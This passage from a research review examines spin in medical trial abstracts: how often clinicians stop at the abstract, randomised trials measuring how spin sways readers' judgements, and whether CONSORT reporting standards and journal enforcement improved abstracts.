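| No spin in the full text | 7 | 81 |

Of the 31 abstracts with spin, 24 belonged to papers that also had spin in the body. For infographics, the figure was 23 of 39, so infographics more often contained spin that the paper lacked. The raters' opinion of one version may have influenced their reading of another, which would exaggerate the overlap. The table also counts any spin as a match, even if the abstract and the paper had different kinds.

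### Which errors the full paper corrects

Short versions of a paper introduce copying mistakes, omit information and favour significant outcomes, and they sometimes strengthen a conclusion. A reader can find all of these problems by comparing the short version with the full paper. Among the tinnitus trials, 60 of the 87 abstracts gave no estimate of the treatment's effect size, but only 10 of the full texts lacked one.

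Other faults appear in the abstract because they are in the paper. Only 17 of the 87 full texts on tinnitus gave a confidence interval with the estimate, so most readers who looked for one would not have found it. Nascimento and colleagues found that spine surgeons reported their primary outcome adequately in 22.5% of abstracts and in only 47.5% of full texts. In the rheumatology trials, 23% of the abstracts had misleading conclusions, but only 7% had conclusions inconsistent with the paper. At least 16% were therefore both misleading and consistent with the paper.

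Evidence from Muller and colleagues suggests that about three-quarters of the spin in abstracts is inherited from the full paper. This estimate is based on 31 abstracts from good journals, and the share would probably be lower in fields where authors write their discussions more carefully than their abstracts. That may be true of low back pain research, where a study of 200 trials found more spin in abstracts than in full texts.

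The press release study shows how much readers' verdicts can change when they judge the results for themselves. One pair of raters assessed each trial from the full paper, using its primary outcome, secondary outcomes and harms, while a different pair used only the press release. The raters with the paper considered the treatment beneficial in 38 of the 70 trials, and those with the release in 55. Releases with spin led to a more favourable verdict than the paper in 48% of cases, compared with 8% for releases without spin. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the pairs, and the raters with the full paper were doing a structured assessment, which takes far more time and training than reading the discussion section.

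## What clinicians do when they read only the abstract

Few clinicians have time to assess a paper that thoroughly between patients. Hoogendam, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of queries sent to PubMed at the point of care*, cite an average of 30 minutes to find and critically appraise an answer through PubMed, the main search engine for medical papers. Many readers stop at the abstract, but it is hard to establish how many, because some of the usual figures come from surveys, in which clinicians describe their own habits, and others from search logs, which record only clicks.

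### What the logs record

Yun and colleagues say that clinicians read abstracts 2.4 times as often as full papers, based on a 2009 analysis of PubMed's logs. In March 2008, PubMed users opened about 67 million abstracts and followed about 28 million links to full texts, which gives the ratio of 2.4. But the logs cover everyone who used the site that month, and many of them were probably not clinicians, since genes and proteins were among the three most common kinds of search, alongside authors' names and diseases. The logs also leave out full papers that people got some other way.

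Hoogendam and colleagues recorded what clinicians actually did. They built a copy of PubMed's search page for the internal medicine department of a Dutch university hospital, and 94 specialists and residents (doctors training in a specialty) used it between October 2005 and January 2007. The analysis covers only searches about patients, a total of 3,205 queries on 1,121 problems. The doctors opened an abstract in 31% of the queries and a full text in 14%. In at least 543 of the 999 queries where they opened an abstract, they did not go on to the paper. Sometimes they could not, because not every abstract had a link to the full text. In most queries they opened nothing, usually after looking at no more than the first ten titles.

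### What clinicians say

*Attitude and behaviour of Dutch Otorhinolaryngologists to Evidence Based Medicine* (Rademaker, Smit and colleagues, 2019) reports that, of 34 ear, nose and throat doctors who had searched the literature in the previous two weeks, only one (3%) always read the whole article. The survey invited all 607 members of the Dutch national society to take part between March and June 2018, and 68 (11%) completed the questionnaire.

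"Always" is also a strict standard. A surgeon who reads the methods and tables of most papers would not meet it, and half of the 34 said they often read parts of an article. The survey therefore doesn't show that 97% of these doctors stop at the abstract. However, 57% of the respondents had a PhD, compared with 46% of the society's members, so the doctors who did not reply may read less.

Another survey asked 54 physicians, who practised mostly in developing countries, whether abstracts are adequate for clinical decisions. Pakenham-Walsh (2025), in *Open access (45) Removing barriers between evidence and impact*, quotes the results from a 2009 letter to the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Fifteen physicians said yes. Another 38, about 70% of the group, said no but gave a reason for not reading further. Of these, 23 had no access to full-text journals and 15 had no time to read them. The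 remaining physician did not use abstracts from the database.

The surveys and logs both show that clinicians often stop at the abstract, and the Dutch hospital log suggests they do so more than half the times they open one. This evidence does not support a precise figure for the whole profession, and all of it dates from 2018 or earlier, before clinicians could ask a chatbot to summarise a paper.

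### Time, paywalls and the bedside

The Dutch surgeons' main obstacle was time. They agreed most strongly with statements that searching for evidence was not a priority when they were busy and that they had too little time per patient to look for answers. Paywalls can explain little of their behaviour, since 88% had access to full-text articles in the consulting room.

Gartrell, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Clinicians’ perceptions of usefulness of the PubMed4Hh mobile device application*, describe time pressure on ward rounds. In the summer of 2015, a researcher followed medical teams on their rounds at the US National Institutes of Health and typed their questions into an app that shows abstracts and "bottom-line" summaries. The researcher usually had time to scan only the first few results, and found answers to 65% of the 66 questions during rounds. The rest needed a reworded search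 or more reading time than the round allowed. When clinicians used the app themselves in 2016, they read about half of their abstracts at the point of care, but they read 79% of the bottom-line summaries, which are even shorter, in the office. If time alone decided how much people read, one would expect the opposite, though the clinicians rated only 74 items in all.

Access to paywalled papers depends heavily on where a clinician works. *Worldwide inequality in access to full text scientific articles* (2019) checked 200 ophthalmology articles and found 115 behind a paywall. The 27 institutions in the study could open 47% of these on average, ranging from none to 95%. Pakenham-Walsh recalls a South African physician who could not access a full paper and, relying on its abstract, switched a programme for preventing HIV infection around birth from an effective therapy to a less effective one.

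*In an Age of Open Access to Research Policies* (2015) reports a trial whose results suggest that physicians view more research articles when they have complete access than when they have the usual partial access. The paper acknowledges that they may not read the articles they view.

### Whether an abstract changes a decision

Reading only the abstract matters mainly if clinicians act on it. Barry, Ebell and colleagues (2001), in *Family Physicians’ Use of Medical Abstracts To Guide Decision Making*, used a postal survey to test whether they do. They wrote to 600 family physicians in three US states and received 289 usable replies. Each physician read three short cases and described how they had treated their last similar patient. They then read the abstract of a relevant study and rated how likely they were to change their approach.

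One abstract contradicted the common practice of covering a scratched cornea with an eye patch. Of the 187 physicians who used patches, 142 (76%) were willing to stop. Another supported a treatment that few used, a combination of two antidepressants for the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia. Of the 245 who did not use it, 179 (73%) were willing to start. The third supported cholesterol-lowering drugs, which most of the physicians already prescribed. Of the 46 who did not, only 11 (24%) were willing to start.

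The researchers varied only the format of the abstracts. Each physician received one of four formats at random: plain text without headings, text with the four standard headings, text with more detailed headings, or a POEM ("patient-oriented evidence that matters"). A POEM is a short critical review that starts from a clinical question, judges whether the study is valid and ends with practical advice.

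| Format | Willing to stop eye patches | Willing to start the drug combination |
|---|---|---|
| No headings | 71% | 78% |
| Four standard headings | 74% | 77% |
| Detailed headings | 77% | 70% |
| POEM | 84% | 67% |

The differences were not significant in either column, and they ran in opposite directions. But the comparison was fairly weak. Barry and colleagues had calculated that they needed 88 physicians per format to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, and the groups in the table had 39 to 67.

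The experiment cannot show whether physicians gave weight to a study's rigour, because every abstract came from a sound study. A physician who checked the methods and one who went straight to the conclusion would both have had good reason to stop using eye patches. To tell them apart, researchers would have to present the same result from a strong study and a weak one. The responses to the POEM offer only a faint hint. It included an explicit statement that the study was valid, but this did not make physicians consistently more willing to change.

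Yun and colleagues cite this survey for the claim that abstracts alone are enough to change most clinicians' care decisions, but that claim goes further than the evidence. Most of the physicians who replied said they would change their treatment, but they said so immediately after reading an abstract about exactly the kind of patient in the case. Barry and colleagues did not observe any treatment, got no answer from about half of the physicians they wrote to, and chose cases that were either uncontroversial or hard to treat well. Some physicians may also have misread the abstract, since 10 of the 99 who already did not use eye patches, as the study in the abstract recommended, said they were willing to change.

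### Abstracts compared with full texts

*A comparison of the accuracy of clinical decisions based on full-text articles* (Marcelo, Gavino and colleagues, 2013) is the most direct test of whether clinicians make worse decisions when they read only the abstract. Seventy-seven residents from four specialty departments of one hospital answered questions on paper about simulated patients. The researchers then randomly assigned them access to either abstracts alone or abstracts and full-text articles, and had them answer the same questions again online. The residents looked something up in 83% of cases, even though some had said they already knew enough.

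The two groups combined gave more accurate answers the second time (p < 0.0001), and the improvement did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.44). This result is the strongest evidence against worrying about abstract-only reading. When the analysis allowed the effect to vary by department, full texts had a barely significant advantage (p = 0.049), which came from the surgeons.

According to the study's abstract, full-text articles led to more accurate decisions, though one department seems to account for this. Gartrell and colleagues cite the same study as showing that abstracts and full texts improved accuracy equally. Both versions overstate the result. A difference in one department out of four is weak evidence of a general advantage, and a non-significant difference does not show that abstracts and full texts are equally good.

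A rough calculation gives an idea of how large a difference the trial could have missed. With two groups of n people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual threshold is about:

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If we assume that the residents were split evenly, with about 38 in each group, and that σ was 20 percentage points, the formula gives about 13 points. The trial would probably not have detected it if full texts had raised accuracy by 5 points more than abstracts did, even though a gain of that size would be well worth having across a hospital.

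The trial also tested the effect of having access to full texts, not of reading them. Residents in the full-text group also had the abstracts and were not required to read further. If they behaved like the Dutch internists, they opened a paper in fewer than half of the searches in which they opened an abstract, and opening a paper doesn't mean studying its tables. If both groups mostly read abstracts, they would probably score about the same.

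The researchers also did not compare accurate abstracts with misleading ones. A simulated case needs an answer that experts can mark as right or wrong, so it probably concerns a question with fairly settled evidence. Spin is most common when a trial's main result was non-significant, and such results are harder to turn into a marked question. Even a misleading abstract might not have changed the comparison, since the full paper often has the same spin.

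The literature probably helped both groups improve, but some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions a second time. The trial cannot separate the two effects because every resident had access to some literature on the second attempt.

### When an abstract is enough

An abstract is enough when it is accurate and answers the reader's question. The eye patch case met both conditions. The study was sound, the patient resembled its participants, and the physician needed to know only whether a common treatment was worth continuing. A doctor who read that abstract and stopped using patches would have gained little from reading the rest of the paper.

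Other questions need details that an abstract has no room for. *Public Access and Use of Health Research* (2011) quotes a medical fellow who was treating a child with severe bleeding from the bladder, which is rare and complicated. The fellow borrowed a friend's password to a university library and found in the full articles the idea of injecting the bladder with an agent that helps blood clot. An abstract might have mentioned the idea, but the fellow said that abstracts alone would not give "enough information to make a meaningful decision". Abstracts are also likely to be insufficient when a clinician needs a dose, a full list of side effects, or the reasons a trial excluded patients like their own.

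Clinicians may not be good at sensing when they need to look further. *Confidence and Information Access in Clinical Decision-Making* reanalysed the data on the residents and compared their confidence, meaning whether they felt they needed more information, with whether their answers were right. The correlation was 0.164, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The residents were judging their own knowledge, not an abstract, but the result is a reason for clinicians not to rely on instinct when deciding whether to read further.

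Accuracy is the harder condition to check, because a reader cannot confirm it from the abstract alone. The reader can at least see whether the abstract names the primary outcome and gives the size of the effect with a confidence interval. If it does not, a clinician cannot learn from it how much the treatment helps, however firm its conclusion sounds. The clinician can look next at the paper's results tables.

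## Randomised trials of how spin changes a reader's judgement

Several research teams have tested how much a misleading abstract changes readers' judgement. They take an abstract with spin, write a version without it, and randomly assign each reader to one of the two. If the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the text.

### The SPIIN trial

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published the first of these trials, SPIIN, in 2014. It used the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts, including the pair about the comparison of fulvestrant with anastrozole. Every abstract reported a trial with a non-significant primary outcome. The team replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A" so that readers could not draw on prior knowledge of the drugs.

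The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes the 300 readers as clinicians who had written up trials, worked on them as investigators or reviewed applications for French national grants. Half read an abstract with spin and half read one without. About five people read each version of each abstract. They answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference |
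|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | +0.71 |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 |
| How important was the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 (non-significant) |
| Do you want to read the full text? | 5.1 | 4.3 | +0.77 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | +0.64 (non-significant) |

The confidence interval for the difference in benefit ratings runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. Spin raised the average rating only to 3.6, well below the middle of the scale, so readers were still doubtful on average.

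Readers of spun abstracts seem to have sensed a problem, since they judged the studies less rigorous, but they still judged the treatments more favourably. These are group averages, so the readers who noticed the spin may not have been the ones it swayed. Spin also made readers more interested in reading the full paper, but doing so might not have corrected their impression, because most of the spin that Muller and colleagues found in abstracts was in the paper too.

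The published interval for rigour, −1.13 to 0.05, almost certainly contains a misprint. It includes zero, although the P value of 0.034 means that the result was significant. An interval of this kind should extend equally far on either side of the estimate. The lower end is 0.54 below the estimate of −0.59, so the upper end should be −0.05, and a minus sign is evidently missing. Chiu and colleagues repeat the interval as printed. Other short accounts of SPIIN contain bigger errors. Tier and colleagues write that readers found the spun abstracts more rigorous, when they found them less rigorous. The ASCO Post says that the team rewrote abstracts to add spin, when it did so to remove spin.

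### Changing only the conclusion

Shinohara (2017) tested how a narrower kind of spin affected Japanese primary care physicians. The study used five abstracts from a database of psychiatry trials, all with conclusions that claimed more than the primary outcomes supported. Shinohara's team made a second version of each abstract by rewriting only the conclusion. Where an original had left out information about the primary outcome, the team added it to both versions so that every reader could see the result of the main comparison.

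The team emailed 7,040 physicians, randomly assigned 622, and analysed 567 after excluding those who did not finish or who spent less than 30 seconds on the page. On average, readers of the overstated conclusions rated the treatment's benefit at 4.10 out of 10, and readers of the rewritten ones rated it at 4.18. The difference was 0.07 (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.42), in the opposite direction to what spin would be expected to produce. The data are compatible with overstatement raising the rating by about 0.28 points, but not by much more.

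These physicians did notice the overstatement, rating the validity of the overstated conclusions at 3.88 and of the rewritten ones at 4.84 (difference 0.97, confidence interval 0.59 to 1.36). More than 60% in each group said they had relied mainly on the results section. Only about 15% named the conclusion, although 42% had said beforehand they usually read it first.

Millar and Budgell (2023), in *Impact of hype on clinicians’ evaluation of trials*, tested the effect of wording alone. They added six promotional items, such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence", to each of four abstracts on spinal care and left the results unchanged. Twelve chiropractors each read two original abstracts and two promotional ones. Their willingness to use the treatment averaged 6.7 out of 10 for the originals and 6.3 for the promotional versions, a non-significant difference. When asked what they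 remembered and what the studies' strengths were, the chiropractors mentioned only seven of the 144 promotional items they had seen in total. But this was a pilot study, and Millar and Budgell calculated that they would need 45 participants to confirm even the largest difference they saw, which was in how novel the study seemed.

The other trial, a 2024 collaboration between Van Hoesel and Marjan Bakker, used abstracts from clinical psychology. In *A Brief Overview of Spin*, Van Hoesel reports that the trial found no effect of spin on how effective readers thought the treatments were, and calls the evidence as a whole "mixed".

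### Changing the results section as well

For *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) invented a trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil, and wrote four abstracts for it. In all four, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. This difference was just significant in two abstracts (P = 0.04) and just short of significance in the other two (P = 0.06). One abstract in each pair had spin, with a title stating that Naranex "improved" patients' condition, results that highlighted women and patients who took their medication as directed, and conclusions that used phrases such as "much better".

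The researchers recruited mainly through student associations and Facebook groups, and told volunteers that the study was about formats for presenting results. Of the 404 people they randomly assigned, 297 finished. About four in five of these were students, mostly in France. Participants rated, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), how much they agreed that Naranex is better than Bulofil.

| Median agreement | No spin | Spin |
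|---|---|---|
| Non-significant result (P = 0.06) | 1 | 6 |
| Significant result (P = 0.04) | 7 | 7 |

Spin moved the median rating from one end of the scale almost to the other when the result was non-significant. It made no visible difference when the result was significant, but the median without spin was already 7, the highest possible rating. The 57 professionals answered much as the students did.

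Spin replaced one misreading with another, because the median of 1 for the unspun abstract was also a poor answer. The five-point jump to 6 reflects both errors. The confidence interval for the non-significant result ran from −0.08 to 2.70, and nearly all of that range favours Naranex, so a careful reader would have chosen something near the neutral 4, or a little above it. The unspun abstract reported in both its results and its conclusions that there was no statistically significant difference, and most readers apparently took this to mean that Naranex was no better. Without any spin, changing the P value from 0.06 to 0.04 raised the median from 1 to 7.

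*Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, by Khanpara and Prakash, describes a 2021 trial with physiotherapists working in clinics. Each was randomly assigned to read either a published abstract with a non-significant primary outcome and spin in its conclusion, or a rewritten version of it. Most of those who read the original did not spot the spin, and they were more confident that the treatment worked than those who read the rewritten version. Khanpara and Prakash call the difference only "moderate". Because they used a single abstract, they could not tell whether other spun abstracts would have had the same effect.

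### News stories for patients

The largest effects on a 0-to-10 scale come from readers who are not clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 members of Inspire, an online community for patients and carers. Each trial had 300 readers and ten news stories. The stories covered laboratory or animal studies in one trial, early human trials without random assignment in another, and later-stage randomised trials in the last. Each participant read one story, either the original with the drug's name changed or a version without spin, and rated the probability that the treatment would benefit patients.

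| Type of study in the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early human trial | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Readers of the original stories thought a drug tested only in the laboratory or on animals was about as promising as one tested in a large trial. More than half of the participants said they relied on health news when making decisions about their health.

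The experiment compared stories containing strong spin with rewritten versions that were more cautious than a plain account. Boutron and colleagues looked for widely shared stories and, when several covered the same study, chose the one with the most spin. In the rewritten versions, they changed every headline, removed or altered interviews in more than half of the stories, and added a warning to all of them. One warning was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. A warning like that would probably lower anyone's rating, so some of the difference in ratings comes from the warnings rather than the spin.

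### The results on one scale

A difference of 0.71 points is a larger effect when nearly all readers give the same rating than when their ratings are scattered from 0 to 10. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings accounts for this variation. For SPIIN, the confidence interval is enough to estimate the standard deviation.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so:

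standard error = (1.35 − 0.07) / (2 × 1.96) = 0.327

The standard error of a difference between two groups equals the standard deviation multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). With 150 readers in each group:

standard deviation = 0.327 / √(1/150 + 1/150) = 2.83

The standardised difference, usually written d, is then:

d = 0.71 / 2.83 = 0.25

Shinohara gives almost the same figure for SPIIN, 0.24. To turn d into a probability, imagine picking one reader of a spun abstract and one reader of a neutral abstract at random. If the ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that the first reader gives the higher rating is:

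Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.177) = 0.57

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and the √2 is there because both readers vary. The result would be 50% if spin had no effect, and it was about 57% in SPIIN.

The other trials that used a 0-to-10 scale published their standard deviations, so only the last two steps are necessary for them. The ranges in the table come from applying the same calculation to both ends of each confidence interval.

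| Trial | Difference with spin | d | Chance that the reader of the spun version rates higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinohara | −0.07 | −0.03 | 49% (45% to 54%) |
| SPIIN | 0.71 | 0.25 | 57% (51% to 63%) |
| Boutron and colleagues, laboratory or animal | 1.7 | 0.68 | 68% (61% to 74%) |
| Boutron and colleagues, early human trial | 1.8 | 0.73 | 70% (61% to 76%) |
| Boutron and colleagues, later randomised trial | 2.3 | 0.90 | 74% (65% to 81%) |

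These percentages are approximate. Ratings cannot fall below 0, so with an average and a standard deviation both near 3, the real distribution must be lopsided. Calculating the standard deviation from a confidence interval can also overestimate it. The interval for the stories about later randomised trials also allows for spin having more effect in some stories than in others, so this method would give a standard deviation of 4.0 instead of the published 2.6, and the chance would drop from 74% to 66%. If SPIIN's interval includes a similar allowance, its true percentage is somewhat above 57%.

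The back-pain trial does not fit in the table because Jankowski and colleagues reported medians and quartiles. When the result was non-significant, at least three-quarters of the readers shown no spin answered 1, and about three-quarters of those shown spin answered 5 or more. The chance that a random reader shown spin gave a higher answer than a random reader shown none is therefore at least about 56% (0.75 × 0.75), and probably much higher.

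### Omission or wording

Clinicians answered similar questions in SPIIN and Shinohara's trial, but the results differed. Chance could be part of the reason, because the two estimates are 0.78 points apart and a rough confidence interval for that gap, 0.05 to 1.51, only just excludes zero. The trials also differed in a way that could matter. Shinohara's team kept the primary outcome visible and changed only the conclusion, while the SPIIN team also changed what the results section showed. Jankowski and colleagues changed the results section too, and they found a large effect.

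This pattern suggests that omission misleads readers more than wording does. Readers can check an overenthusiastic conclusion against the figures a few lines above, and most of the physicians in Shinohara's trial said they relied on those figures. They can't do this if the abstract leaves the figures out. Boutron and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the larger effects of spin in news stories, which usually give less detail than abstracts about a study's design, size and results.

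The hypothesis needs some care, though, because the spun abstracts did not always hide the main result. The SPIIN abstracts had many kinds of spin, including incomplete reporting of the primary outcome, but both versions of the fulvestrant abstract that Yun and colleagues reprint give the same hazard ratio and confidence interval for that outcome. Jankowski and colleagues' spun abstract also included the P value of 0.06 and its interval. It left out the plain statement that the difference was non-significant and the overall result for pain intensity, also non-significant, and reported favourable subgroups instead. If omission was responsible, the damage came from a slanted selection of results around the primary outcome, and reporting the primary outcome was not enough to prevent it.

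One of several rival explanations is that Shinohara's overstatements were too mild. Two of the five "overstated" conclusions included the disappointing result. The conclusion about exercise for menopausal symptoms, for example, cited "strong evidence" that the treatment did not relieve hot flushes and similar symptoms, then mentioned possible small improvements in sleep, insomnia and depression. That sentence probably misled few physicians. A trial with bolder conclusions might have found an effect even with the primary outcome visible to readers.

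Readers' expertise does not easily explain why the trials' results differ. SPIIN found a larger effect than Shinohara's trial, though its readers were experienced researchers and most of Shinohara's were not. If research experience protected readers, the opposite would be expected. Within Shinohara's trial, spin also had no significant effect on the physicians who had never led a study. Expertise may still help explain why spin swayed patients reading the news so much more, but they also read a different kind of text.

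SPIIN asked readers whether the treatment "would be beneficial to patients", and Shinohara asked how beneficial it was. Answers to both questions are hard to interpret when the comparison is with another active drug. A reader could correctly conclude that fulvestrant is no better than anastrozole and still expect it to benefit patients, so a high rating is not necessarily a mistake. Jankowski and colleagues avoided this problem by asking whether one drug was better than the other, which may have made their readers' answers more extreme.

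The trials also differed in breadth. SPIIN used 30 pairs of abstracts, Shinohara used five, and Jankowski and colleagues used a single invented study. More than 50 physicians read each version of Shinohara's abstracts, so the result is fairly precise for those five but may not hold for others. The large effect in the back-pain trial might depend on something peculiar to its one text.

Omission seems to me the most likely of these explanations, but weak overstatements could explain Shinohara's result nearly as well, and none of the trials can separate the two. Separating them would take an experiment with four versions of each abstract, varying independently whether the results section is complete and whether the conclusion is overstated. Shinohara's team calculated that it needed 506 readers to detect an effect the size of SPIIN's. Detecting a difference of that size between two effects takes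 about four times as many, so the experiment would need roughly 2,000 readers.

### Which physicians judged well

In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (2019), Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues reanalysed Shinohara's data to see which physicians had recognised the overstatements. They counted a physician as judging properly if he or she rated the validity of an overstated conclusion below 5, or that of a sound conclusion at 5 or above. Of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion, 159 (56%) rated its validity below 5.

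The odds of judging an overstated conclusion properly were about three times as high for physicians who had led a clinical study as for other physicians (odds ratio 2.97, confidence interval 1.65 to 5.34). Every additional ten years since graduation cut the odds by about a third. Neither attending a workshop on evidence-based medicine nor reading more abstracts made a clear difference.

The advantage of research experience shrinks when one looks at the sound abstracts too.

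| Gave the conclusion a validity rating below 5 | Had led a study | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated conclusion | 71 of 106 (67%) | 88 of 180 (49%) |
| Sound conclusion | 47 of 94 (50%) | 75 of 187 (40%) |

The experienced researchers were more likely to give a low rating to any conclusion, good or bad. Half of them gave one to a conclusion with nothing wrong with it. The gap between their two rows is 17 percentage points, against 9 for the other physicians, so they may have been somewhat better at telling good conclusions from bad. But chance could easily produce an 8-point difference between groups of this size. Much of their apparent skill at detecting spin came from rating everything more harshly, as Tsujimoto and colleagues suspect.

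The result for older physicians is harder to attribute to severity, because time since graduation had no clear relation to how they rated sound conclusions. Tsujimoto and colleagues point out that evidence-based medicine became compulsory in Japanese medical schools only after 2001, so many older physicians never studied it as students. (One sentence in their discussion says that physicians with longer practice judged better, which contradicts their own tables.) The explanation is reasonable, but the finding that workshops made no clear difference is some evidence against it. The participants were also volunteers, and only 11% of the physicians who received the invitation visited the study's website.

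### From ratings to treatment

All of these trials measured readers' ratings, not the treatments people gave or took. Chiu and colleagues examined 35 reports on spin and judged that only one contained evidence about decisions. That report compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration. Three of the articles put a favourable spin on trials that the agency judged questionable or negative. This comparison does not show that any clinician prescribed differently because of the spin.

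A small shift in ratings could affect a fair number of decisions if many clinicians are close to using a treatment. Suppose that every clinician in SPIIN would use a treatment they rated above 5. If ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.83 and averages of 2.9 for neutral abstracts and 3.6 for spun ones, about 23% of clinicians who read neutral abstracts would use the treatment, compared with about 31% of those who read spun ones. The cut-off is invented and the bell curve fits poorly, so these figures only illustrate how a shift of 0.71 points might matter.

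Real decisions also differ from the experiments in ways that could make spin more or less harmful. A clinician normally knows the drug's name and may have used it, read a guideline on it or heard a colleague's opinion, all of which would weaken the influence of one abstract. But the physicians in Shinohara's trial typically spent nearly three minutes on the task, whereas someone looking for an answer during a ward round may read only the conclusion. The same overstatement could do more harm there, because the reader would miss the figures that reveal it.

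## Which reporting standards and editorial checks improved abstracts

Hurried clinicians may skip a paper's results section, but journal editors can decide what its abstract must contain. Editors have tried checklists, fixed headings, added warnings, instructions to authors and extra rounds of review. Researchers have tested most of these measures, but not always on the same outcome, and a measure that improves one outcome may not improve another.

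### Completeness, accuracy and spin

An abstract can be complete and accurate and still have spin. It is complete if it contains the items that a reporting standard requires, such as the number of patients in each group, and accurate if it is consistent with the full text.

Suppose the abstract of the invented migraine trial gives the design, the number of patients, both percentages, the confidence interval, the side effects and the funder, and then calls the drug "a promising new option". The abstract is complete and every figure is right, but the conclusion is spin. A second abstract that fairly concludes the trial did not settle whether the drug works would still be incomplete if it left out the side effects.

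Completeness is easier to measure than accuracy or spin, because a rater needs only the abstract and a checklist. Checking accuracy also requires the full paper, and spotting spin requires judgement, so even trained raters often disagree about it. This is probably why so much of the evidence on reporting standards concerns completeness.

### What CONSORT for Abstracts requires

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) dates from 1996, but for its first twelve years it gave little guidance on abstracts, and many abstracts contained very little detail. Hopewell and colleagues' 2008 guide to CONSORT for Abstracts cites a review of 494 abstracts from an oncology conference. Only nine described how researchers kept the next treatment assignment hidden from the staff enrolling patients, and only 26% gave the size of the effect and its statistical significance. In another review, 107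 papers reported data on adverse events, but only 66 mentioned harms in the title or abstract.

The CONSORT group surveyed editors, clinicians and methodologists about 27 candidate items for abstracts, settled the list at a meeting of 26 people, and published it in January 2008. The 2025 revision of CONSORT includes an updated table for journal abstracts.

| Part of the abstract | 2008 list | Change in the 2025 table |
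|---|---|---|
| Title | Identifies the trial as randomised | Moved to the main checklist |
| Authors | Contact details, for conference abstracts only | Dropped |
| Methods | Design, participants and settings, treatments, objective, primary outcome, method of assignment, who did not know the assignments | Design includes the trial's aim, such as superiority or equivalence |
| Results | Numbers assigned and analysed, primary outcome in each group with effect size and precision, harms, trial status | Harms for each group; trial status dropped |
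| Conclusions | General interpretation of the results | None |
| Other | Trial registration, funding | None |

Several of these items make common kinds of spin harder. When an abstract gives the primary outcome for each group, with an effect size and confidence interval, authors can't hide a disappointing result behind a better secondary one. The 2008 guide adds that an abstract focusing on a secondary outcome should identify the primary one. If no important adverse events occurred, the authors should say so.

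The list sets much looser requirements for the conclusion. According to the guide, authors should keep it consistent with the results, balance benefits against harms and avoid over-generalising, but the item itself requires only a "general interpretation". The published abstract on fulvestrant gave the primary result, as the list requires, but still called the drug "as effective as" the one it was compared with. An editor checking the abstract against the list would have found nothing wrong with that claim.

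The 2025 explanation by Hopewell and colleagues warns against spin by name. It tells authors not to distort the results or report only the statistically significant secondary outcomes and subgroups, but this advice is in the accompanying text, not the table of items. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that authors keep using the existing extensions, including the one for abstracts, until the CONSORT group has aligned them with the new checklist. The revision therefore changed the requirements for abstracts only slightly.

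### Publishing the list and enforcing it

*Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the 2008 CONSORT list changed abstracts in five leading medical journals. The study sampled up to 60 trial reports per journal per year from 2006 to 2009, 955 in all.

The five journals had responded to the list differently. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention it in their instructions to authors. The *BMJ* mentioned it but had no policy for enforcing it. *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* mentioned and enforced it. They either emailed authors at the revision stage to ask for an abstract that followed the list or had assistant editors change the abstract late in the process.

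The researchers scored each abstract on nine items that fewer than half of the abstracts had reported in 2006. These were the trial design, how the trial's investigators generated the random sequence, how they concealed it, who was unaware of the assignments, the number assigned, the number analysed, the primary result with its effect size, harms, and funding.

A simple comparison of scores before and after January 2008 would credit the list with any improvement that was already under way. The team therefore used an interrupted time series, which fits a line to the months before a change and checks whether the later months depart from it. In simplified form:

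score in month t = a + b·t + c·(after) + d·(months since the change) + error

Here a is the starting level and b is the existing monthly trend. The term "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, so c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the trend. The model used 25 months before the change and 20 after it, leaving out the three months in between while the journals adjusted.

Scores in the two enforcing journals rose sharply. The table also shows a second score based on the five items reported least often in 2006, when fewer than a fifth of abstracts included them.

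| *Annals* and *The Lancet* | Nine items | Five rarest items |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Just before the list | 2.56 | 0.42 |
| Immediate jump | +1.50 | +1.03 |
| December 2009 | 5.41 | 2.91 |
| Expected in December 2009 from the earlier trend | about 3.5 | about 0.65 |

The expected values in the last row follow from the published comparisons, in which the December 2009 nine-item score was 53% above the trend and the five-item score was 4.5 times the trend. The nine-item score rose by 3.9 in four years, and about half of that rise would have happened if the earlier trend had continued.

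The other three journals showed no significant change in level or slope. The jump in the enforcing journals was 1.90 items larger than the change in the others (P = 0.0006).

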